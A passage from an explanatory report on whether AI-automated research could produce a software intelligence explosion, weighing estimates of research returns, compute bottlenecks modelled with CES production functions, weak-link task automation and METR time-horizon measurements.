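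They then halved the range, to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more computing power every year and a software intelligence explosion would have to happen without that growth. The threshold of 1 is twice the bottom of the new range and half the top. Whether they expect acceleration therefore depends heavily on the halving, and nobody has measured how large that adjustment should be.

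As a rough check, Eth and Davidson looked at algorithms in general. The median family of algorithms improved by 28% a year on large problems, while the number of US programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which gives an *r* of 4. They warn against relying on this figure, which comes from the quick method and uses programmers and graduates as a very loose measure of the people who improve algorithms.

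In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill applied the Bayesian method to language models. Using the number of papers on language processing and deep learning as the research input, they estimated *r* at about 1.9, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 3.2. Their central estimates for computer vision and reinforcement learning were also above 1, but the ranges extended below 1.

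They also estimated returns using OpenAI's own inputs between 2022 and 2025. The company's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard fell about threefold a year. As continuous annual rates, these are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1.

To combine computing power and staff into one input, Ho and Whitfill weighted each by its approximate share of research spending, two thirds for computing power and one third for staff. This gives a total input growth rate of (⅔ × 1.3) + (⅓ × 0.85), or 1.15. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an *r* of about 0.96.

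| Field | Source | Research input | Central *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess, 2013–2024 | Erdil and colleagues | Tests completed | 0.83 | 0.6–1.1 |
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | Erdil and colleagues | Authors | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | Erdil and colleagues | Authors | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | Erdil and colleagues | Authors | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
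| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | Erdil and colleagues | Authors | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| AI software, growing computing power | Forethought | Mixed evidence | – | 1–4 |
| AI software, fixed computing power | Forethought | Mixed evidence | – | 0.5–2 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | Papers | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | Papers | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Language models, 2022–2025 | Ho and Whitfill | OpenAI's staff and computing power | 0.96 | – |

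The ranges are 90% ranges, except for Forethought's, which are best guesses. The one for chess follows from its standard error.

The rows aren't independent evidence that *r* is above 1. All the estimates that use authors or papers as the input share a method and a database, and Forethought's guess draws on some of them. The two results for language models are the most relevant to current AI, and they fall on opposite sides of the threshold because they use different measures of research input.

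### Whose research counts?

Neither measure of input covers all the research that improved language models. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, which let information skip layers of a neural network. Language models depend on them, but the idea draws heavily on work in computer vision, which a count of language papers leaves out. A count of OpenAI's staff leaves out the research at universities and competitors that the company learned from.

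Including outside research would probably raise the estimate based on OpenAI. Academic staff and computing power have grown more slowly than the company's, so total input grew more slowly too. If the true growth rate of total input was 0.8 rather than 1.15, the same software progress would give an *r* of about 1.4 instead of 0.96. But Ho and Whitfill suggest the correction may be smaller, because ideas from outside the leading companies often haven't been tested on very large models and so may matter less.

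Paper counts could instead understate how fast research effort has grown, if companies keep a larger share of their research secret than they used to. The true *r* would then be lower than 1.9.

The problem is general. Someone who studies chess programs, for example, could count only the people working on the leading programs or everyone who writes game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow count tends to grow much faster because it starts from almost nothing, so it gives a lower *r* for the same progress. Erdil and colleagues would like to choose the input that best explains the output, but they often find that no available measure predicts progress significantly better than assuming research has no effect.

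### How fast do algorithms improve?

Measures of software progress differ at least as much. OpenAI found that training efficiency in image recognition doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, while Erdil and colleagues use an estimate of 9 months for 2012–2022. OpenAI also found doubling times of 4 to 6 months for translation, 4 months for the board game Go and 25 days for the video game Dota, though over shorter periods and with rougher methods.

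An Epoch AI analysis of language models from 2012 to 2023 estimated a doubling time of 8 months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. The price of running a model of a given quality has halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021, but prices also fall when chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits. Forethought chose about 6 months as a compromise.

If research input grows as fast as in the estimate based on OpenAI, a doubling time of 14 months gives an *r* of 0.52, 8 months gives 0.90, and 5 months gives 1.45. The uncertainty in a single measurement of software progress is therefore large enough to include both a clear fizzle and a clear acceleration. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a central estimate of 1.07 for efficiency, but finds that sources differ tenfold on how fast efficiency improves.

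Part of the disagreement comes from describing software with one number. An innovation may save a lot of computing power on large problems and little on small ones, or help much more on a narrow test than on a broad one. The average rate also doesn't show changes over time. Ho and Whitfill assume steady progress because they have no finer data, but they suspect that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped up progress.

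Measuring intelligence instead of efficiency would lower *r* if intelligence has risen more slowly than efficiency, but could raise it if a small rise in intelligence is worth many additional researchers. Nobody has enough data to say which effect is larger.

### What produced the gains?

Dividing progress by research effort attributes all of the progress to that effort. Some of it may have had other causes, which might not contribute to an intelligence explosion with a fixed stock of chips.

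One possible cause is better data. Statistical studies of published models usually can't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training data, because developers tend to change both with each new model. Ho and Whitfill would consider a software intelligence explosion less likely if most of the gains came from data. An explosion would still be possible, since AI systems could also improve the data, for instance by filtering it or building practice environments for other models.

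Growing computing power is a more serious problem for the estimates. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have historically improved at similarly rapid rates, perhaps because faster hardware let researchers try more complex ideas. Researchers may also have found easy improvements at each new scale because nobody had worked at that scale before. If computing power stops growing, they will have to keep looking for improvements at the same scale, and these could become harder to find much faster than they did in the past.

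The size of an improvement sometimes depends on scale. Suppose a new design needs half as much computing power as the old one in a small training run, but only a tenth as much in a run a thousand times larger. If companies scale up their runs a thousandfold, the measured gain grows from a factor of 2 to a factor of 10. The additional factor of 5 counts as software progress, even though it came from scaling up the runs and required no new idea.

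In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) retrained small models with and without particular innovations. The innovations they tested accounted for only a small part of the progress that earlier studies had estimated. Most of the gain they could explain came from the switch to transformers, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over the previous design grew with the size of the training run. Progress in small models was therefore much slower than the usual figures suggest.

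*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and validate. A company with abundant AI researchers but no additional chips might therefore struggle to find improvements like those that mattered most in the past, though it could still find others.

These findings support lowering *r* for a fixed stock of chips, but they don't establish by how much. If half of the measured doublings depended on larger training runs, *r* would fall by half, which is the size of Forethought's adjustment. But companies already at large scale would keep the gains that scale has brought them and lose only those that further scaling would have brought.

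### Counting computing power as a research input

Ho and Whitfill make a larger correction because the growth equation leaves out the computing power that experiments need.

They use a standard formula from economics, the Cobb–Douglas function:

research input = *K*^ε · *L*^(1 − ε)

*K* is the computing power for experiments, *L* is research labour, and ε is the percentage by which research input rises when *K* rises by 1%. In a competitive market, ε should equal the share of research spending that goes to computing power. OpenAI's 2024 budget included about $1 billion for research computing and $700 million for salaries, which puts computing's share at 59%. The share rises to about 75% if the calculation counts only research staff, includes their company stock, and uses a broader definition of R&D. Ho and Whitfill take the average, about two thirds.

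With ε at two thirds and *K* fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research input by a factor of only 2^(1/3), or 1.26. The condition for acceleration changes from *r* > 1 to (1 − ε) · *r* > 1, so *r* must be above 3. Dividing the estimates by three and keeping the threshold at 1 is equivalent. The estimate for language models then falls from 1.9 to about 0.63, the one for computer vision from 1.3 to 0.43, and the one based on OpenAI's inputs from 0.96 to 0.32. Even the top of the undivided range for language models, 3.2, is only just above the threshold of 3.

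This correction may be too large. Ho and Whitfill hold the supply of experiments fixed along with the number of chips, but better software can also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If it did so as quickly as it reduced the compute needed to run each AI researcher, the supplies of experiments and researchers would grow equally fast and the threefold cut would disappear.

The calculation also counts each doubling of training efficiency as one doubling of research labour. Davidson estimates that it is worth two. That would raise the corrected figure for language models from 0.63 to about 1.3, above the threshold again. The figure based on OpenAI's inputs would rise from 0.32 to 0.64 and stay below the threshold.

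The correction could instead be too small, because the Cobb–Douglas formula assumes that enough additional researchers can always make up for a lack of computing power. If in reality they can't, research eventually grows no faster than the supply of experiments, and no value of *r* would produce an explosion on its own. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, found that labour could readily replace computing power, but hardly at all once they allowed for the need to experiment at the scale of leading models.

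### Experiments that could improve the estimates

Ho and Whitfill think further analysis of the same historical data would add little, and propose controlled experiments instead. To find out how much of software progress comes from training data, researchers could train models with old and new algorithms on both old and new data. If new data improved the old algorithms nearly as much as the new ones, researchers could estimate how much data and algorithms each contribute.

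Another experiment would give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how many improvements they find. Random assignment would help because, in the historical record, the teams with the most computing power may also have the best people. If the two-thirds weight is right, a team with a tenth of the computing power should achieve about a fifth as much research as an equally skilled team with the full amount. A much smaller loss would make the threefold correction hard to defend.

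The third proposal is to test whether improvements found in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, AI researchers could do most of their work with small experiments, and a fixed stock of chips would hold them back less. Gundlach and colleagues' retraining tests are a start, since they measure how an innovation's value changes with scale. Nobody appears to have published a trial with randomly assigned computing budgets.

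Such experiments would still not cover leading models, because showing that an improvement works in one requires enough computing power to train it, which only a few companies have. The growth equation may also fail after automation. Economists developed it for economies in which research input grows by a few percent a year, but in a software intelligence explosion the input could grow by orders of magnitude within a few years.

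## Could a fixed supply of computing power stop the acceleration?

AI research is largely experimental. Researchers can rarely tell by reasoning alone whether a change to a training procedure will help, so they train one model with the change and one without it, and compare the two. Both runs need chips. If AI systems did all the research, a company might have a million researchers with promising ideas but only enough chips to test a few thousand ideas a week.

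Tom Davidson sets out the sceptic's case in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Better planning can make each experiment more useful, but only up to a point. After that, faster progress takes more experiments, and each gain takes more than the last because ideas get harder to find. With a fixed stock of chips, progress would then slow no matter how many researchers were available.

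AI researchers also run on chips. A company with too many AI researchers could switch some off and use their chips for experiments, but the gain is limited. If half the chips run researchers and half run experiments, moving nearly all the researchers' chips to experiments can at most double the number of experiments.

### How a ceiling arises

The Cobb–Douglas formula, which Ho and Whitfill used to correct *r* for computing power, has no ceiling, because enough extra labour can always make up for missing chips. Economists have a more general formula, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function:

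research input = [α · *K*^ρ + (1 − α) · *L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

*K* is the computing power for experiments, *L* is research labour, and α is the weight on computing power. ρ (rho) sets how easily one input can replace the other, as measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is 0, σ is 1 and the formula reduces to Cobb–Douglas. When ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and the scarcer input limits output.

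Suppose ρ is −0.2, so that σ is about 0.83. With equal weights and *K* fixed at 1, research input is [0.5 + 0.5 · *L*^(−0.2)]^(−5), which equals 1 when *L* is 1. As *L* grows, *L*^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero and research input approaches 0.5^(−5) = 32, so even unlimited labour can't raise it more than 32-fold.

| Growth in research labour | Research input, σ = 1 | Research input, σ ≈ 0.83 | Research input, σ ≈ 0.71 |
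|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 1,000-fold | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 100,000-fold | 316 | 20 | 5.5 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 32 | 5.7 |

The last column is close to Oberfield and Raval's (2014) estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing. Epoch AI used that figure to argue that an explosion driven by software alone would end before software became ten times as efficient. Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which gives ceilings from about 2 to about 100.

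### When acceleration stops

A ceiling on research input eventually stops acceleration, though progress continues. As research input nears its limit, AI research behaves like a human team of fixed size, and its percentage growth rate falls as ideas get harder to find.

Acceleration ends well before that. Suppose *r* is 3, near the top of the estimated range for language models. With equal weights, 1% more labour at first raises research input by 0.5%. Progress accelerates only while this gain is above 1/*r* percent, or one third of a percent. The gain falls to that level once labour has grown 32-fold if ρ is −0.2, or only 5.7-fold if ρ is −0.4. (These numbers match the ceilings only because *r* is 3.) The 5.7-fold result is consistent with Epoch AI's claim. The acceleration is also weak, since with ρ at −0.2 and λ at 0.6 the growth rate peaks only about 19% above its starting level.

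Sudden automation could skip the accelerating phase. If AI systems supplied a thousand times as much labour overnight, research input would rise tenfold, but a further 1% increase in labour would then raise it by only 0.2%. Progress would accelerate after that only if *r* were above 5. Otherwise the company would get a large one-off speed-up, followed by a slowdown.

Whitfill and Wu conclude that a software intelligence explosion requires two things. Labour must be able to replace computing power readily enough, and AI systems must improve themselves faster than new ideas become harder to find. How demanding the second condition is depends on σ:

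- If σ is above 1, *r* must be above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by labour's weight must be above 1. With equal weights, *r* must be above 2.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that ideas get *easier* to find as software improves.

Whitfill and Wu find the last case fairly implausible, because even a fixed team of human researchers could then produce an explosion.

### Evidence from four AI companies

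To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how companies responded to changing prices. Suppose the price of computing power halves relative to wages. If σ is 1, a company that minimises its costs buys twice as much computing power per employee, so the split of its spending between computing power and wages stays the same. If σ is higher, it buys more than twice as much.

Their data cover OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. They report 27 observations, each for one company in one year, although the years listed add up to only 25. They fitted the CES formula in two ways and got opposite results.

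The baseline version, with computing power and labour as the two inputs, gives a σ of 2.58. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. This suggests that the two inputs are good substitutes and that a shortage of chips wouldn't prevent an explosion.

The other version replaces computing power with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. The estimate of σ is then −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Training runs grew so quickly that the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies spent a larger share of their budgets on such experiments instead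 of replacing them with staff.

The two versions lead to different conclusions because they are based on different assumptions about which experiments are useful. Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 experiments, each using 1% as much computing power as its largest training run. Its algorithms then become ten times as efficient. If experiments on models of the old capability are still informative, the company can run 1,000 of them. But if it uses the new algorithms to train a more capable model with the same computing power as before, and useful experiments must still use 1% of that amount, it can still run only 100.

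### How reliable are the estimates?

The data on research computing power are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu had one report that OpenAI's spending on research computing and training computing had a ratio of 1 to 3 in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. A constant error in the ratio would do little harm, but if the true ratio changed over time, it could distort both results. This is a particular problem for the near-frontier version, because a fixed ratio means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

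The ratio is also doubtful. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* notes that the report listed $3 billion for computing power to train models and $1 billion for research computing, but didn't make clear what the categories meant. Epoch AI's *R&D vs training compute* estimates that only about 10% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D computing that year went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research.

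Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different samples and methods. The near-frontier estimate stayed close to zero or became more negative, but the baseline estimate was less stable. It fell to 1.49 (standard error 0.67) when they used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 (standard error 0.10) when they calculated the price of computing power differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, while the baseline estimate is above it. With equal weights, 0.89 would imply a ceiling of about 325-fold, although its standard error means that a value of 1 is also plausible.

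Whitfill and Wu don't firmly favour either version. The baseline has better data, but if it is correct, adding the size of training runs to the regression should change the estimate of σ less than it does. More recent work hasn't resolved the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists experimental computing power as a possible bottleneck, and Tadepalli leaves its role to future research.

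### Do better algorithms make experiments cheaper?

Davidson replies that the real input to research is experiments rather than chips, and that better algorithms increase the supply of both experiments and researchers. In the CES formula, doubling both doubles total research input, whatever the value of σ. If efficiency gains apply equally to both, an explosion again requires only that *r* be above 1.

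Efficiency gains may not apply equally to AI researchers and experiments. AI researchers mostly need chips to run finished models, while many experiments need them to train new ones. A technique that reduces the computing power needed to run finished models could greatly increase the number of AI researchers without reducing the computing power needed for a training experiment. If researchers and experiments are poor substitutes for each other, whichever grows more slowly limits the rate of progress.

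A sceptic can also argue that only near-frontier experiments matter for algorithmic progress. Davidson replies that the world could run fewer and fewer of these experiments over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the global supply of AI computing power. If these experiments were a serious bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but he sees no sign that it did.

The historical record is less clear than this reply suggests. Josephson points out that an experiment on dozens or hundreds of leading chips may be small compared with a full training run, but would have been huge a few years earlier. Such mid-sized experiments may have been large enough to show which ideas work at scale, and they would stop growing if the stock of chips were fixed.

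Algorithmic progress may also appear steady partly because training runs have grown. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. Measured logarithmically, 88% of that gain came from two changes whose value depends on the scale of training. If growing training runs kept the measured rate of progress high, we can't conclude from that rate that researchers were able to run enough experiments.

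### Can researchers learn from small experiments?

Davidson also argues that companies could extrapolate from small experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides evidence for this. It examined 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half could have been developed with no more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. About half could also have been developed with no more than eight H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip.

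These figures cover only the experiments in the original publications. They leave out failed ideas, early trials and later work to confirm that an innovation still works in larger models. A company that tries 50 ideas to find one good one uses computing power on all 50.

Barnett also found that, among innovations that needed significant computation, the amount needed grew about 2.5-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of 4.1-fold a year for the training runs of notable models. At these rates, experiments shrink by about 38% a year relative to leading training runs, and after five years their relative size is only 9% of what it was. This suggests that useful experiments have grown, but more slowly than the largest models, so the truth would lie somewhere between Whitfill and Wu's two versions. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, and researchers may have used larger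 experiments simply because they had the chips.

Small experiments can also lead researchers to reject good ideas. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces how much memory a language model needs. In 2019 researchers tested it mainly on small models, for which memory wasn't a serious problem, so its value became clear only as models grew. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), the paper by Josephson's team, tested several innovations on a model with 165 million parameters. The innovations it classed as dependent on scale either had no effect or made the model slightly less capable. Three others together improved efficiency about 3.5-fold, so a company could still make some progress with small runs alone.

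Researchers can partly get around the problem by running an experiment at several small sizes and measuring the trend. Gundlach and colleagues did this for transformers and LSTMs, the earlier design that transformers replaced, using models with at most 29 million parameters. Transformers were about 8 times as efficient at reaching an easy standard of performance and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. Anyone who saw that trend would have had good reason to try transformers at larger scale, although Gundlach and colleagues ran the comparison already knowing that transformers had succeeded.

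Extrapolating from small models can also mislead. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing computing power between larger models and more training data. Later researchers found that the rule was wrong, partly because it was based on small models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that correcting it increased efficiency 3.7-fold at the scale of 2023 models. Davidson's reply is therefore weaker for the innovations that have mattered most, whose benefits depend on scale, than for those that help at every scale.

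### Could better researchers get more from each experiment?

AI systems may become better at research as well as more numerous. They could choose more promising experiments, design them to answer several questions at once and stop failing ones early. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median answer was six times as fast.

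Eight guesses are weak evidence, and a large gain may not be repeatable. If one experiment in 20 currently produces a useful result, avoiding all the failures makes research at most 20 times as fast. Speeding it up further requires experiments that each reveal more than today's successful ones. *TasteVal*'s measurements suggest that the gains from choosing experiments better have not run out, but they don't show how large those gains could get.

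Davidson adds that research needs only one route that avoids the bottleneck. If large training experiments became too scarce, for example, companies could shift to improving scaffolds or training data. This weakens the argument that any single shortage of chips would stop the acceleration, but the alternative route would have to keep producing gains for many rounds.

### Do estimates from other industries apply?

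Davidson also gives several reasons not to apply manufacturing estimates to AI research. The estimates typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would raise it by orders of magnitude. They measure the effect of more workers, not more intelligent or faster ones. AI researchers can also run experiments at a thousandth of the usual size, an option with few equivalents in factories.

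Estimates of how easily labour and capital can replace each other tend to be higher over longer periods. Davidson cites Jones's explanation that companies need time to develop production methods suited to a new mix of inputs. AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks instead of years. But for most of economic history, capital became more plentiful relative to labour. An explosion on fixed hardware would make labour more plentiful relative to capital, so the long-run record is also an uncertain guide.

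These objections make σ for AI research uncertain, but they don't show that it is high. To argue for a higher value, Davidson relies on his judgement of what unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers could achieve with today's chips. He finds it implausible that they would speed up progress by a factor of less than 10, and somewhat implausible that the factor would be less than 30. He therefore puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. He acknowledges that someone who believes in a low limit on the speed-up has no reason to accept that range.

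Davidson concludes that limited computing power probably wouldn't stop an explosion in its early stages. He gives a 10–40% chance that, despite such bottlenecks, effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware. But if ρ is near the lower end of his range, an explosion could start fast without continuing to accelerate. At ρ = −0.2, a thousandfold increase in labour still makes research input ten times as large, but by then the feedback from further labour is weak.

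### What would decide between the two versions?

Whitfill and Wu's versions differ on what happens when the largest models stop growing. In the baseline version, progress depends on how many researchers and chips a company has, not on the size of its largest training run. In the near-frontier version, a company that adds chips without enlarging its training runs can do a larger number of useful experiments, so its algorithms should improve faster.

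OpenAI's recent history provides a rough test, because the company used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. Unusually fast algorithmic progress around that time would support the near-frontier version, but OpenAI was also developing reasoning models, so the cause of any speed-up would be hard to identify. Ho and Whitfill also suggest checking the historical record to see whether software progress comes mostly from companies with many chips or repeatedly from the same researchers.

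A controlled trial would give a clearer answer. Experimenters could give equally skilled teams the same number of chips and the same amount of time, then ask some to improve a small model and others a model that takes ten times as much computing power to train. They would test every improvement at the full size of the team's model. If both groups achieved similar percentage gains, small experiments would be a good substitute for large ones, as the baseline version assumes. If the group with the larger model achieved only about a tenth as much, the number of near-frontier experiments would be the bottleneck. Repeating the trial with increasingly capable AI researchers would show whether better judgement reduces the gap.

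## Can progress accelerate while some research still needs people?

The rule that progress accelerates when *r* is above 1 applies only once AI systems do all of the research. Until then, people have to do some of it, such as deciding which question deserves a month of experiments, and their work can hold up the rest even at a company with plenty of chips.

AI can speed up research long before it does all of it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as before, even though staff mostly used AI as an assistant, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). But progress can keep accelerating only if the work that needs people shrinks quickly enough.

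### How the remaining tasks come to set the pace

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming and manufacturing, tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Their products become cheap, and people spend a larger share of their money on services that improve slowly.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) applies this idea to research. In its model, new ideas require many different tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is below 1, so more of one task can't fully make up for too little of another. When machines take over a task, it becomes cheap and plentiful, and doing more of it adds little. Progress then depends on the tasks that are essential but hard to improve. Computing speed, for example, has risen by a factor of about 100 billion since the Second World War, yet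 economic growth hasn't accelerated. In research, computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test (Jones, 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*).

Automation also frees people to work on the remaining tasks. Suppose 100 researchers are spread evenly over 100 tasks. If AI takes over 50 of the tasks, each remaining task gets two people instead of one, and if it takes over another 25, each gets four. Aghion and colleagues show that a fixed number of researchers can sustain exponential growth if machines keep taking over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. If automation stops partway, research gets a one-off boost and the long-run growth rate stays the same.

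These results depend on σ being below 1. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues set σ to 1 and found that automating only 13% of tasks in every sector could make economic growth explosive. They acknowledge that this rules out bottlenecks, which they consider important, but add that growth could still explode despite bottlenecks if machines took over new tasks fast enough.

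### How high is the ceiling?

Suppose AI can do 90% of research tasks, and AI labour is free and unlimited. All the people move to the remaining 10%, so each of those tasks gets ten times as many people as before. If tasks are strict complements (σ = 0), the task with the least labour limits research capacity, which therefore rises exactly tenfold.

If σ is above 0, the abundance of work on the other tasks makes up for part of the shortage. Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the research organisation GovAI, derives the general formula:

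maximum research capacity = *L* ÷ (1 − *a*)^(1/(1 − σ))

*L* is the number of people and *a* is the share of tasks that AI can do. If σ is 0.61, the exponent is about 2.56, and the ceiling is 10^2.56, or about 370 times the original capacity. Moving people to the tasks AI can't do accounts for a factor of 10, and substitution between tasks for a factor of about 37.

The ceiling rises steeply as AI becomes able to do the last remaining tasks. When AI can do 99% of tasks, the ceiling is 100-fold for strict complements and about 134,000-fold if σ is 0.61. But Tadepalli takes 0.61 from a model of the whole economy, and notes that nobody has estimated σ for research tasks.

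### Weak links in the economy

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call essential tasks *weak links* and estimate how much they slow economic growth. They use a σ of 0.3, which would lower the ceiling at 90% automation from about 370-fold to 27-fold. One of their reasons for using this value is that the share of US business income that pays for computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000, even though a computer chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen.

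With this σ, infinite productivity in the tasks that make up a third of the economy would raise total output by less than a fifth if all other work stayed unchanged. If the freed workers and equipment could move to the remaining tasks, the gain would be nearly 80% under Tadepalli's formula.

Jones and Tonetti also estimate that at least 87% of productivity growth since 1950 would not have happened if US businesses had stopped automating new tasks that year, even with machines still improving at the tasks they already did. The result relies on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks machines had taken over in each decade. If the true rate of automation was half as high, the estimated gap between how fast machines and people improve would shrink from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

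Their preliminary simulations of the future cover the automation of both research and production. If AI continues the pattern of US business as a whole, economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some of the tasks. The computer-industry case scores about 2 on their measure of feedback, where the threshold is 1, but the explosion takes some 40 years. An economy can therefore be well above the threshold and still accelerate slowly, because the weak links take time to disappear.

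### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli asks whether AI research itself could remove its weak links fast enough. His model keeps the number of people and chips fixed and separates two kinds of progress:

- *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.
- *Efficiency* is how much output one unit of computing power produces on those tasks.

Many copies of a weak system can't always replace a strong one. In Tadepalli's model, extra copies can't help with a task that none of them can do.

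The table applies his formula to a company with 100 people and a σ of 0.61. It shows research capacity as the number of human researchers who would provide the same capacity without AI.

| Tasks AI can do | AI labour worth 900 researchers | AI labour worth 900,000 researchers | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 420 | 589 | 591 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 31,000 | 37,000 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 710,000 | 13 million |

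In the top row, a thousandfold gain in efficiency raises capacity by only 40%, because people still have to do half of the tasks. In the left-hand column, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% adds no capacity. The company has the labour of 1,000 researchers in total, and greater capability only spreads the same AI labour over more tasks. When efficiency and capability both improve, capacity rises more than a thousandfold.

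To turn this into a condition for an explosion, Tadepalli uses Jones's growth equation, with research capacity in place of the number of researchers. As the level of technology *A* rises, efficiency grows in proportion to *A*^η, and the share of tasks that need people shrinks in proportion to *A*^(−μ). Progress keeps accelerating if both of these ratios are above 1:

efficiency returns = λη ÷ β

capability returns = λμ ÷ ((1 − σ)β)

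λ and β again measure duplicated work and the fishing-out of ideas. Efficiency returns are *r* applied to the supply of AI labour, and capability returns are the same measure applied to the ceiling on research capacity. The smaller of the two determines long-run growth, so even very high capability returns can't rescue a process with efficiency returns of 0.9.

In the earlier example, where λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, efficiency returns are 1.2 if η is 1. If σ is 0.61, capability returns are above 1 when each doubling of *A* removes more than about 20% of the work that still needs people. If people did 10% of the tasks at first, their share would have to fall below 8% after one doubling and below 6.4% after two. For strict complements, each doubling would have to remove more than 44% of the work that still needs people.

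Sustained acceleration doesn't require full automation. In Tadepalli's model, people keep some share of the tasks at every level of technology, but that share can shrink fast enough for progress to keep accelerating. If it shrinks too slowly, progress may still accelerate for a while, until research capacity gets close to its ceiling.

### How METR measures time horizons

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates the growth of capability from METR's time horizons, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled professionals on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. AI systems then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates their success rate to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the success rate on this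 curve is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the AI takes.

On METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite of 228 tasks, the longest time horizon of any model has doubled every 131 days since 2023. The previous suite gave a doubling time of 165 days for the same period (METR, 2026), so the choice of tasks noticeably affects the estimate.

The strongest models are now near the limit of what this suite can measure. METR can locate a model's 50% point only if the suite has enough tasks that the model often fails, and long tasks are scarce because having people complete them is expensive. METR estimates that 31 tasks take eight hours or more, but only five of those lengths come from successful human attempts, and none of the five is above 18.5 hours. In May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values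 above 16 hours were unreliable. By then, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updates METR's measurements. The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities continue to improve exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Tadepalli's estimates predate the update and use the Time Horizon 1.1 suite.

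### From task length to an automated share

Tadepalli assumes that an AI system can do every task up to its time horizon and none above it. The share of research that still needs people is then the share of working hours in tasks longer than the horizon. He estimates that share from the METR tasks whose length comes from human attempts. In that sample, 74% of the hours are in tasks longer than four hours.

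For longer tasks, he fits a Pareto distribution, so each doubling of the horizon removes the same fraction of the remaining human work. With his fitted exponent of 1.31, that fraction is 60%. The human share falls from 74% at a four-hour horizon to about 30% at eight hours, 12% at 16 and 5% at 32.

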